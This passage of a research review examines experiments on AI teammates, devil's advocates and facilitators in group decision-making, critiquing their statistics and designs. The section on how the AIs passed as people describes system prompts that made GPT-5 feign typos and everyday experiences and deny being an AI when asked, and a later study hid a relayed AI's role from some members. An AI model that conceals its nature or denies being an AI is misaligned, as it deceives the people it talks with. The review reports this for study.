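| Two people, one supportive AI | 178 |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | 183 |
| One person, two supportive AIs | 88 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | 88 |
| One person, one AI of each kind | 90 |

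Every AI had an assigned stance, so a comparison with the all-human teams cannot separate the effect of that stance from the effect of replacing a person with an AI.

Each team did one of three tasks. In the survival task, participants imagine they have survived a plane crash in the Canadian borderlands in January and rank 12 salvaged items, such as a compass and a cigarette lighter without fluid, by their value for survival. Experts have supplied a correct ranking. In the ethical task, participants decide whether a driverless car should swerve and kill its passenger, stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or choose at random, and they justify their answer. In the creative task, they outline a film about artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities.

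Participants first did the task alone, then discussed it with their team by text chat for ten minutes, and then did it alone again. The change between the two solo attempts measures how much each person improved. Yan and colleagues did not score the team's joint answer, so the experiment can't show which teams made better decisions together.

The researchers excluded 142 of the 1,047 people who entered the study, including 67 who had contributed very little to the discussion. Excluding those 67 could bias the results, because if a contrarian AI made some people go quiet, the analysis left out the people it affected most.

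### How the AIs passed as people

Both kinds of AI shared most of their system prompt, which told the model to write casually, keep each message to 20 words or fewer, make occasional spelling mistakes, mention everyday experiences and deny being an AI if anyone asked. The supportive prompt added instructions to respond warmly, praise ideas, ask others what they thought, build consensus and disagree gently. The contrarian prompt told the model to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt consensus and assert its own view. It also told the model to be blunt, mildly dismissive and occasionally annoyed or indifferent.

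A timing program kept the AIs from replying instantly or taking over the chat. About every 25 seconds, varied randomly by up to 25%, it checked the chat and gave the AI a 50% chance of posting. Over ten minutes, with about 24 checks, an AI would post around 12 messages, about as many as a person typically did. After three messages in a row, an AI had to wait until someone else had written. If two AIs tried to post at once, the program delayed one by ten seconds.

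Everyone in the chat, human or AI, appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought each teammate was a human or an AI. All figures are percentages.

| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.8 | 52.4 | 16.8 |
| Human | 27.6 | 55.8 | 16.6 |

People identified 30.8% of AI teammates as AI, but they also identified 27.6% of human teammates as AI. The gap of 3.2 points could easily be chance, so these figures don't show that people could tell AI teammates from human ones. They also can't show how many people were suspicious during the discussion, because the question itself suggested that a teammate might be an AI.

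### Psychological safety and discussion quality

Psychological safety is team members' sense that they can speak up or make mistakes without being punished. Participants measured it by rating seven statements, such as one about whether it was safe to take a risk on their team. Two raters who did not know which teams included an AI scored the quality of each discussion. They considered how many well-explained ideas it contained, how members engaged with each other's ideas and whether the team moved towards a conclusion.

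Yan and colleagues report that, compared with an all-human team, one contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by 0.67 SD and discussion quality by 0.86 SD. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 SD and did not reliably change psychological safety. The paper presents these as general effects, but its regression tables show that they come from the film task alone, the statistical model's reference task. Subtracting the published averages gives the difference, in SD, between teams with one AI and all-human teams on each of the three tasks.

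| Outcome and AI | Film | Ethics | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, contrarian | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Safety, supportive | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Discussion quality, contrarian | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Discussion quality, supportive | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Individual improvement, contrarian | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| Individual improvement, supportive | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

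One contrarian AI did much less harm in the ethical and survival tasks than in the film task. Averaged over the three tasks, it lowered safety and discussion quality by about a third of a standard deviation each. The differences between tasks are uncertain, because none remained significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many tests. The supportive AI's benefit to discussion quality was more consistent.

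Two contrarian AIs did more harm to psychological safety, lowering it by an estimated 0.88 SD in the film task, 0.58 in the ethical task and 0.60 in the survival task. Each participant in these teams was outnumbered by what looked like two disagreeable people. But there were only 88 such participants, and the film result was only just significant after correction (p = .049).

Most people still felt fairly safe. In the film task, the median safety score was about 40 out of 49 with supportive AIs, 35 with one contrarian AI and 33 with two. A score of 35 is an average of 5 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint of 4. Satisfaction with the team in that task was also 0.41 SD lower with one contrarian AI, but the difference was not significant after correction.

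The scores for discussion quality are harder to interpret because the raters judged the whole chat, including the AI's messages. The scoring guide gives the lowest mark for engagement when members ignore or dismiss ideas, and the highest mark for progress when the team reaches a well-reasoned consensus. The contrarian AI was prompted to dismiss ideas and interrupt consensus, and the supportive AI to build consensus. Part of the effect may come from the AI following these instructions, even if its presence didn't change how well the people discussed the task. The safety ratings don't have this problem because they record what the participants felt.

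### Better survival rankings

A person's error in the survival task is the sum, over the 12 items, of the distance between their ranking and the experts':

error = Σ | person's rank − experts' rank |.

Ranking the whiskey first when the experts rank it ninth adds 8 points to the error score. For 12 items, the total ranges from 0 to 72, and a random order has an expected error of (n² − 1)/3, where n is the number of items, or about 47.7.

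*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on argumentation, reports these errors. The average error before the discussion was 46.1, barely better than chance. Afterwards it was 43.2 for people from all-human teams, 37.3 for those who had worked with a supportive AI and 32.5 for those who had worked with a contrarian one.

In the main paper's analysis of the survival task, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 SD more than people from all-human teams (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.19). The paper's text gives 0.88, which is the difference between this effect and the estimated effect in the film task (−0.03).

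Contradiction can't fully explain the improvement, because people in all five kinds of team with an AI improved more on average than people in all-human teams. People with two supportive AIs had an advantage of 0.62 SD, which was also significant after correction. The advantages with one supportive AI (0.39), two contrarian AIs (0.43) and one AI of each kind (0.46) were not significant after correction.

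A simpler possibility is that the AIs knew more about the task. The model was GPT-5, according to the companion paper, and the exercise and its expert ranking appeared in a 1987 textbook. GPT-5 may have encountered the answers in training, or it may know more about surviving in the cold than most people do. Replacing one of a team's three people with a well-informed AI could improve the others' rankings whether the AI was pleasant or rude.

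Comparing teams with one contrarian AI and teams with one supportive AI removes most of this difference, since both AIs used the same model. People with the contrarian AI improved by 0.46 SD more than people with the supportive one (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.81). This was significant on its own (p = .010) but not after correction for all 15 comparisons between types of team (p = .126). The contrarian stance may well have helped, but the evidence is much weaker than the comparison with all-human teams suggests. The estimated gain with two contrarian AIs was only about half as large as with one, although that drop could be chance.

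Disagreement could help more in this task than in the others. When people start barely better than chance, a team that agrees quickly will probably agree on a poor ranking, and an objection gives it a reason to reconsider. A film plot has no expert answer that an objection could move people towards. In the ethical task, raters scored how well participants recognised the problem, argued and considered other perspectives, not which option they chose.

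Neither kind of AI reliably changed how much individuals improved in the film and ethical tasks, but the experiment could have missed moderate effects. For one contrarian AI in the film task, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.39 to +0.33 SD.

Participants made their second ranking shortly after the discussion, so they could have improved by copying a teammate's proposed order without understanding the reasons for it. Only a later test with a different survival problem would show whether they had learned anything they could use again.

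### What happened inside the discussions

Two companion papers analyse what people and AIs wrote. The paper on argumentation, by Yan and colleagues, covers 92 survival teams, and *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 film teams. Both include only all-human teams and teams with one AI.

These papers probably aren't independent of the main experiment. All three describe the same timing rules and a pilot with the same results. The argumentation paper's analysis of rankings includes 60 people with each kind of AI, the same numbers as in the main paper's survival task. Jin and colleagues' 30 all-human teams would contain 90 people, the same number as in the main paper's film task. But this overlap is less certain because they describe their participants as university students, while only 61 of the 905 people in the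 main paper gave their occupation as student. Matching results in these papers should not count as replications unless the authors confirm that the samples are separate.

The AIs did not crowd people out of the survival discussions. Participants wrote a median of 10 messages in all-human teams, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian one, and the differences were not reliable. Words were also divided among team members about as evenly in all three kinds of team.

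To see how the arguments changed, two human coders labelled each of 3,160 messages by its function, such as offering a new idea, asking the others a question or disagreeing. The researchers then counted which kinds of message appeared within a few messages of each other. With a supportive AI, questions inviting others' views appeared more often near messages that combined people's ideas. With a contrarian AI, new ideas appeared more often near disagreements, and claims without reasons appeared more often near claims with reasons. With either AI, facts about the scenario appeared more often near a correct application of a principle, such as the need for shelter in extreme cold.

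Yan and colleagues take these patterns as signs that AI teammates improved the group's reasoning, but the counts include the AI's own messages. A contrarian AI's objections raise the count of disagreements, and a well-informed AI of either kind raises the count of correct principles. Jin and colleagues found that AIs wrote most of the challenges in the film discussions, while only people commented on how the team was working. More critical remarks in a transcript are therefore poor evidence that the people in the team became more critical.

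The analysis of individual participants avoids this problem because it uses only their own messages. People made smaller errors in their final rankings when a larger share of their reasoning applied a correct principle to the situation. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with an error about 1.5 points lower. Neither how much people wrote nor how far they built on other people's ideas was reliably related to their error. These are only correlations, and people who already knew more about survival may have both reasoned and ranked better.

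Better reasoning by participants doesn't seem to explain the contrarian AI's advantage. People who had worked with it finished with errors 10.7 points lower than people from all-human teams, and the gap was still 9.7 points after adjusting for people's first rankings and how they had participated and argued. Something these measures missed must account for most of the gap. For example, participants may have used information from the AI in their rankings without repeating it in the chat.

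That information wasn't always right. In one sample message, a contrarian AI dismissed the lighter as useless because it had no fluid, and recommended making a fire with steel wool and sparks. The experts rank the lighter first because it can still make a spark, and the steel wool second because it can serve as tinder. The paper doesn't report how often the AIs' claims were correct, which makes it harder to tell whether people gained from good information or from having to defend their own choices.

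Jin and colleagues report that, in the film task, the contrarian AI reduced satisfaction and psychological safety but did not improve people's creative writing. They measured creativity with software that estimates how widely the ideas in a text range in meaning, whereas the main paper used human raters. The lack of a creative gain therefore doesn't depend on one way of scoring, even if most of the writers were the same people in both papers.

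### Disagreement or rudeness?

The prompts gave the two AIs different manners as well as different stances, although the main paper describes both as constructive teammates that differed mainly in stance. The contrarian was told to be abrupt, dismissive and sometimes indifferent, which can make people feel unsafe even when the objections are sensible. The experiment therefore can't show whether a polite contrarian would have had the same effect.

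Yan and colleagues checked the AIs' language with software that counts words in categories such as positive emotion and conflict. Contrarian AIs used more negative and moralising language than people did, by 0.62 to 0.73 SD. Supportive AIs used more positive and friendly language, by 0.61 to 0.85 SD. The two kinds of AI did not reliably differ in length.

The researchers then tested whether these word counts could explain the effects on the teams. The nine language measures together explained little of the drop in psychological safety from teams with supportive AIs to teams with contrarian ones. They accounted for 0.09 SD, which could be chance, and left 0.56 SD unexplained. The contrarian AIs' lack of positive emotional language seemed to explain part of the drop in discussion quality, but the combined effect of all nine measures narrowly missed statistical significance.

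The contrarian AI's tone may still have contributed to the loss of safety, because a word count is a crude measure of rudeness. A curt "whatever" in reply to someone's idea contains no angry or moralising word, but it can discourage that person from offering another. The researchers suggest that interruptions or violated expectations may have played a part.

Tone may also help to explain why psychological safety fell less in the survival task than in the film task. Participants in the survival task gave the contrarian AI median ratings of 5 out of 7 for being supportive and 4 for being contrary, compared with 6 and 2 for the supportive AI. Blunt disagreement may have seemed helpful about practical questions, such as whether a lighter works without fluid, but it could feel more personal when the subject is a story someone has just invented. The experiment did not test this explanation.

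To separate the effects of disagreement from those of rudeness, researchers would need at least two contrarian AIs that raise the same objections, one courteously and one curtly. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made little difference in advice about personal conflicts, but this doesn't rule out an effect of rudeness, because neither tone they tested was as harsh as an annoyed teammate's.

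### What concealment changes

Yan and colleagues' main idea, which they call the "social blindspot", is that an AI can influence a team even when people don't recognise it as an AI. Their data support this in a basic sense, since people could hardly identify the AIs and yet reacted to them. That reaction is unsurprising, because a person who believes a rude teammate is human has good reason to feel less safe. The study had no human actor playing the contrarian, so it can't show whether an AI's influence differs from that of a person who behaves the same way.

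The researchers also tested whether the effects depended on how well people could tell AIs from humans. Adjusting for this ability hardly changed the estimates for teams with one AI. The drop in safety in the film task, for example, stayed at 0.67 SD. But almost nobody could tell the difference reliably, so there was little variation to adjust for. A more direct test would compare people who thought the contrarian teammate was an AI with people who thought it was human.

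A further analysis found that supportive AIs did better than contrarian ones, whether people were good or bad at spotting AIs. The published figures for this can't be right. They give the difference in team satisfaction as 43.08 points in all three tasks and at both levels of ability, but the satisfaction scale has ten items scored from 1 to 5, so no difference can exceed 40 points. The 43.08 figure is close to the average satisfaction score, which suggests that the researchers reported averages instead of differences.

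It is therefore unclear what would happen if the team knew from the start that one member was an AI. People might take its bluntness less personally, which would protect their sense of safety. They might also give its objections less weight, which could eliminate the improvement in their survival rankings.

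## AI devil's advocates in group discussions

An AI can bring disagreement into a team by posing as a rude colleague. It can also do so more openly, as an announced devil's advocate whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Groups used human devil's advocates long before AI, and psychologists still disagree about how well the role works.

### Assigned and genuine dissent among people

Groups usually appoint a devil's advocate to prevent groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term in 1972 to describe groups that want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. The evidence that groupthink causes bad decisions is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that most studies of it rely on retrospective ratings of how much a group disagreed. People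 who believe that good decisions need dissent may remember less of it when a decision went badly.

Experiments with appointed dissenters give better evidence. Management researchers compared devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking and with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan and a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reports that earlier studies had found both techniques led to better strategic decisions than consensus did. In the paper's own data, groups using either technique produced better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone, while consensus groups did not. Some of this research involved experienced people, such as the middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy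 and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989). But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that these techniques also give a discussion more structure, which might help even without the disagreement.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned dissenter can replace a real one. She describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments attributed to other group members, all written by the researchers. Two members shared the participant's preference for a low sum. In the dissent conditions, another member, B, argued for a high one. B's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed B meant them, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

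Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly led people to bolster the view they already held. In the new experiment, they counted and rated people's solutions to a problem and varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. The authentic dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position. Nemeth's experiments show that authenticity affects how people think, but not whether it helps a group reach the right answer, since a compensation award has no right answer.

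*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the effects of genuine and contrived dissent among 201 employees and managers. The researchers put them in three-person groups whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favoured option. Genuine disagreement prevented this better than devil's advocacy did, partly because it affected the groups' confidence. A less biased search should help a group decide well, but the researchers measured the search, not the accuracy of the decision.

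The 2006 experiment did measure accuracy. Three-person groups had to choose the best of four job candidates in a hidden profile task, where each member holds some facts that the others lack and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them.

| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Facts divided, all favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
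| Facts divided, members disagreed but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts divided, members disagreed and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when no member favoured the best candidate, although that result was only just significant (p = .044). Having a member who did helped much more. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in such a task, but its method of creating disagreement worked poorly.

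None of these experiments shows how much accuracy a group loses by using an assigned dissenter instead of a genuine one. The management studies, which measured decision quality, used only contrived dissent. The 2006 experiment measured accuracy but used only genuine dissent. Nemeth's experiments and the 2002 experiment compared the two kinds, but they measured thoughts, solutions or information search.

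### An AI that argues against another AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date, as the devil's advocate. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three, and each group judged whether eight real defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from a separate AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

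The researchers deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes. In the cases that groups could receive, it was right for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of everyone else. A group that used it well would therefore follow it on some cases and overrule it on others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one of four versions. Each version opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most of the group had held at the start. It either posted three short criticisms at the beginning and nothing more, or took part throughout. The interactive versions checked whether each message analysed the case, and then whether its writer agreed with the position the devil's advocate was meant to oppose. They wrote a sentence or two challenging the reasoning only if both were true.

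Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 SD compared with no advocate (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = .047). Since each answer is either right or wrong, that is at most about seven percentage points, or one extra correct decision for every two groups. The evidence is also weak, because Chiang and colleagues compared four advocates with the control on three outcomes, and one result at this level among 12 tests could easily be due to chance.

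The researchers interpret the gain as more appropriate reliance on AI. However, this advocate did not significantly change how often groups followed RiskComp when it was right, or how often they followed it when it was wrong. The improvement appears only when these two measures are combined.

Surprisingly, the gain came mainly from the cases included in RiskComp's training, where the advocate was usually arguing for the wrong answer. An advocate that always opposes RiskComp argues for the right answer on only 37.5% of those cases, compared with 62.5% of the cases left out of the training. If the effect is real, people can't simply have been adopting the advocate's conclusion. They may have reasoned better because they had to defend their own, and groups with an advocate did write about 198 more words than groups without one. Each group saw only two of the left-out cases, so the experiment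 could easily have missed a benefit on them.

People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest of the five conditions. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups with no advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable. Some participants praised the advocate's questions, while others mocked it for repeating itself or asking about facts that nobody had.

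In follow-up work, *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to challenge the explanations that accompany an AI's predictions, for example by pointing out that two methods of explaining the same prediction disagree. The paper offers sample prompts but doesn't test them on people. In other follow-up work, Korean researchers studied how an AI devil's advocate affects a group member with less power than the others.

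### Three seniors and a junior

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in 12 groups of four. The researchers randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior". Seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone was paid the same in the end.

Each group made two business decisions by text chat, choosing an employee to promote and a company to hire as a contractor. They made one decision with an AI advocate and one without. Each decision had a safe option, an ambitious one and a compromise. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, and juniors had instructions to prove themselves with bold results, so the junior usually began as the only member who disagreed with the rest of the group.

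The advocate ran on GPT-4o and spoke about once every eight messages. One part of the system summarised the view gaining support. Another acknowledged that view and then gently challenged it with a Socratic question, which asks people to examine their reasons. A third part compared the draft with earlier messages so that the AI would not repeat itself. The advocate was much more polite than the contrarian teammate in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

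All ratings below are averages on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. The changes in psychological safety and workload were not significant, but with only 12 juniors, the experiment could have been too small to detect a meaningful benefit or harm. The statistical model also treated the three seniors in each group as independent, though they took part in the same conversation. This probably makes the seniors' results look more certain than they are.

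The juniors' satisfaction doesn't show whether their groups made good decisions. Neither business decision had a right answer, and the researchers had no other measure of whether a group chose well. A junior could be happier because the group seriously considered the ambitious option, because the AI took some of the pressure off, or because someone else had objected too. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and people's opinion of their own performance moved in opposite directions, so one can't be used to measure the other.

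### When the AI speaks for the junior

An AI that invents its own objections may miss the one that a junior member is afraid to raise. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed that the junior member send a private message to the AI, which rewords it and posts it to the group as its own opinion. They expected junior members to feel safer because nobody could punish them for a view that seemed to come from a machine.

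*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the relay with 96 people in 24 groups, using the same roles and tasks. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. Half the groups had an AI that produced its own counterarguments, and half had the relay. The relay AI also produced counterarguments when the junior had sent nothing, so that seniors could not tell which messages came from a person. Only the junior knew the relay existed.

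The relay made juniors feel worse.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

After adjustment, juniors' psychological safety was 1.40 points lower with the relay than without AI, while counterarguments barely changed it. With the relay, juniors were also less satisfied with the outcome, felt that they had less influence and reported more mental demand and time pressure. Seniors' ratings hardly changed. Juniors typed about 130 more characters on average with the relay, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

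Interviews suggest why the relay failed. Seniors often disregarded the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring an objection hurts nobody when the AI invented it, but with the relay, the junior watched the group brush aside their own idea and couldn't claim it without giving up their anonymity. Some juniors also disliked the formal wording or found it hard to wait for the AI's next turn.

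The experiment can't show which of these problems caused the harm, because the relay changed several things at once. Juniors had a second conversation to manage, and the AI mixed their views with invented ones. The group might have given a junior's view more attention if the AI had said it came from a member, though in a group of four the seniors could probably have guessed which one.

The counterargument half of this study is probably the 2025 experiment reported again. The juniors' average psychological safety score with counterarguments is 4.08 in both, with the same spread, and several interview remarks are almost identical. The improvement in satisfaction has therefore probably been found only once. If the data are the same, the published averages imply that juniors in the relay groups rated their safety at about 4.83 for the decision they made without AI. Their average with the relay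 would then be about 1.7 points lower, a bigger difference than the table suggests.

Neither AI gave juniors much power over the result. About 80% of all decisions matched the seniors' preference, which shows that juniors can be more satisfied with a discussion even when the seniors still usually get their way. It doesn't show that the groups chose badly, because the tasks had no right answer.

### Four choices in designing an advocate

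The experiments differ in whom the AI opposed, when it spoke, what people knew about it and whose opinion it expressed.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, counterarguments | Lee and colleagues, relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes | The other AI or the initial majority | The view gaining support | The view gaining support |
| Speaks | At the start only, or in reply to members | About every eight messages | About every eight messages |
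| Labelled as AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the junior's part is secret |
| Expresses | Invented objections | Invented objections | The junior's view, mixed with invented objections |

Arguing against RiskComp's prediction seemed to work slightly better than arguing against the majority, but the difference in accuracy was not quite significant (p = .064). Chiang and colleagues suggest that criticizing the majority may lower people's confidence and make them less willing to talk. When the group's first view matched RiskComp's prediction, both kinds of advocate argued for the same answer, but when the group disagreed with RiskComp, the advocate against RiskComp took the majority's side. Part of its advantage may also have come from supporting people who were right to distrust the model.

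The evidence on timing is just as thin. Interactive advocates reduced reliance on RiskComp's mistakes slightly more than silent ones did, but the difference was again not quite significant (p = .063). An AI that replies to what someone has just said can address their actual reasoning, but it may object too often. Objecting at fixed intervals of eight messages limits this problem, but the group may have moved on by the time the objection arrives. One senior in the 2025 experiment found the AI useful at first and then increasingly ignored it.

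All these advocates were labelled as AI, unlike the undisclosed contrarian teammates in Yan and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues report that several participants thought they would have paid more attention to messages from a person. This suggests that a hidden advocate would have more influence, but none of these studies compared the same objections with and without the label. Hiding the AI would also deceive the group, and the relay already deceived the seniors about where some objections came from.

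The results suggest that juniors are more comfortable when the AI invents objections than when it relays theirs, but they don't settle which leads to better decisions. A junior may know something that the AI doesn't, and in the hidden profile experiment groups did best when a member already favoured the right option. An AI that automatically opposes the majority supports the right option only when the majority is wrong and, if there are more than two options, the AI picks the right alternative.

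### Whether people discount a machine's assigned dissent

Nemeth's objection to devil's advocates combines two ideas that apply differently to machines. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, because a good reply can't change the mind of a person who never held the view. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, adds that assigned advocates have little to gain from pressing their case, so they often give in to the consensus.

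A language model can keep objecting for as long as its instructions require, and it has no friendships or promotion to lose. It also doesn't need conviction to be persuasive. Jones and colleagues told an AI to argue for an assigned answer, and it won over most people even when that answer was false. Using a model also spares a human member the discomfort of being the group's official opponent.

The problem of pretence remains, and it may be worse. Sincere disagreement from a colleague who has read the same file is itself a reason to look again. But when everyone knows a machine was told to disagree, an objection it makes without giving reasons is as uninformative as the verdicts of the always-contradicting adviser in the two-option example. People are right to discount such an objection. In Chiang and colleagues' cases, the opposite of RiskComp's prediction was correct only about 44% of the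 time, and a group that always followed the advocate would have done worse than one that always followed RiskComp.

An AI's arguments can be useful even if it was told to disagree, because a fact that the group has overlooked is just as useful from the AI as from a sincere colleague. But people may dismiss the arguments along with the verdict, as some of the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study seem to have done. Those seniors said that they ignored the AI because it was an AI, not because someone had told it to disagree. To separate the two reasons, researchers could repeat Nemeth's experiment with identical arguments from four sources: a sincere person, a person assigned to disagree, an AI that reached its own conclusion and an AI instructed to disagree. Using a task with a right answer would also show whether discounting the arguments makes the group less accurate.

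One possible remedy is to let the AI judge the case independently and object only when it disagrees. It would then sometimes agree with the group, so its objections would be informative. Chiang and colleagues write that language models could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their own prompts fixed the AI's position in advance. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a dissenter was less effective in the role of devil's advocate, even when known to believe the assigned position. If people treat machines as they treat each other, the AI should probably not be called a devil's advocate.

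Nemeth does approve of one kind of assigned dissent. She tells Behavioral Scientist about an investment firm that, after deciding to buy a stock, requires someone to spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. She calls this close to a clone of authentic dissent, because working seriously through the reasons you might be wrong stimulates your own thinking. An AI could write the same memo in seconds, but nobody at the firm would have done that thinking.

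## Groups with an AI facilitator, and panels of AI advisers

A group can agree on a bad decision even if nobody has flattered or misled its members, because each member may know facts that the others need but haven't heard. An AI facilitator tries to bring those facts out by managing the discussion, for instance by asking quiet members to speak. It usually doesn't recommend an option, whereas each AI on a panel of advisers gives its own opinion.

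### How three careful people reach the wrong verdict

The hidden profile task reproduces this problem in the laboratory, and *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a small example. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty, and five equally strong facts are relevant. Everyone knows the two facts that point to guilt (G1 and G2), but each person knows only one of the three that point to innocence (I1, I2 and I3).

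| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | G1, G2 | I1 | Guilty |
| Ben | G1, G2 | I2 | Guilty |
| Cara | G1, G2 | I3 | Guilty |
| All facts together | G1, G2 | I1, I2, I3 | Innocent |

All three have weighed their own facts correctly, yet they would all vote for the wrong verdict. Because their votes rest on the same two facts, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

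Sharing a little information isn't enough to fix this. If only Ana mentions her innocence fact, Ben and Cara each know two facts that point to guilt and two that point to innocence, while Ana still has more evidence of guilt than of innocence. Even if everyone lists everything they know, six of the nine remarks will point to guilt, because all three people will mention both G1 and G2.

Such repetition can mislead people who have all the facts. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), people listened alone to descriptions of applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. People who heard each point only once rated the first applicant at 60 out of 100 and the second at 46. When the recording repeated the first applicant's bad points and the second's good ones, the ratings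 were 55 and 56. An explicit warning to ignore repetitions didn't help, since the ratings were then 55 and 60. In a second experiment, the better applicant stayed ahead, but with less than half the original lead.

Groups generally struggle with hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them.

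### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI facilitator could solve the problem. The researchers recruited 1,475 people for 281 five-person groups, each of which spent ten minutes choosing one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. With each good point counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member held only some of the facts, and on those Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2, so everyone began with a reason to prefer the wrong city.

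Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message reminding them to share what they knew. The others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had no facts about the cities and had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. The AI posted every 90 seconds.

Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. One reason may be that the AI addressed particular members in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Being addressed directly made some quiet people contribute, although one participant felt singled out.

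| Share of groups (%) | No help | Reminder | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39 | 44 | 47 | 61 |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60 | 48 | 47 | 63 |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31 | 21 | 30 | 23 |

The differences in the last two rows are not significant. The figures imply that the AI's effect on the final choice, compared with no help, has a 95% confidence interval from about 23 points worse to 6 points better. The experiment is therefore unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

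With the AI, 63% of groups had mentioned enough facts for a simple tally to favour Eldoron, but only 23% chose it, a gap that missing facts can't explain. The groups' choices were almost twice as strongly related to the tally of facts they had mentioned about Myloria as to the tally for Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept judging new facts in light of their first preference. The tally is a debatable standard, though, because it gives every fact the same weight, and a group could reasonably care more about transport than about friendly residents.

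### A facilitator that brought groups to agreement

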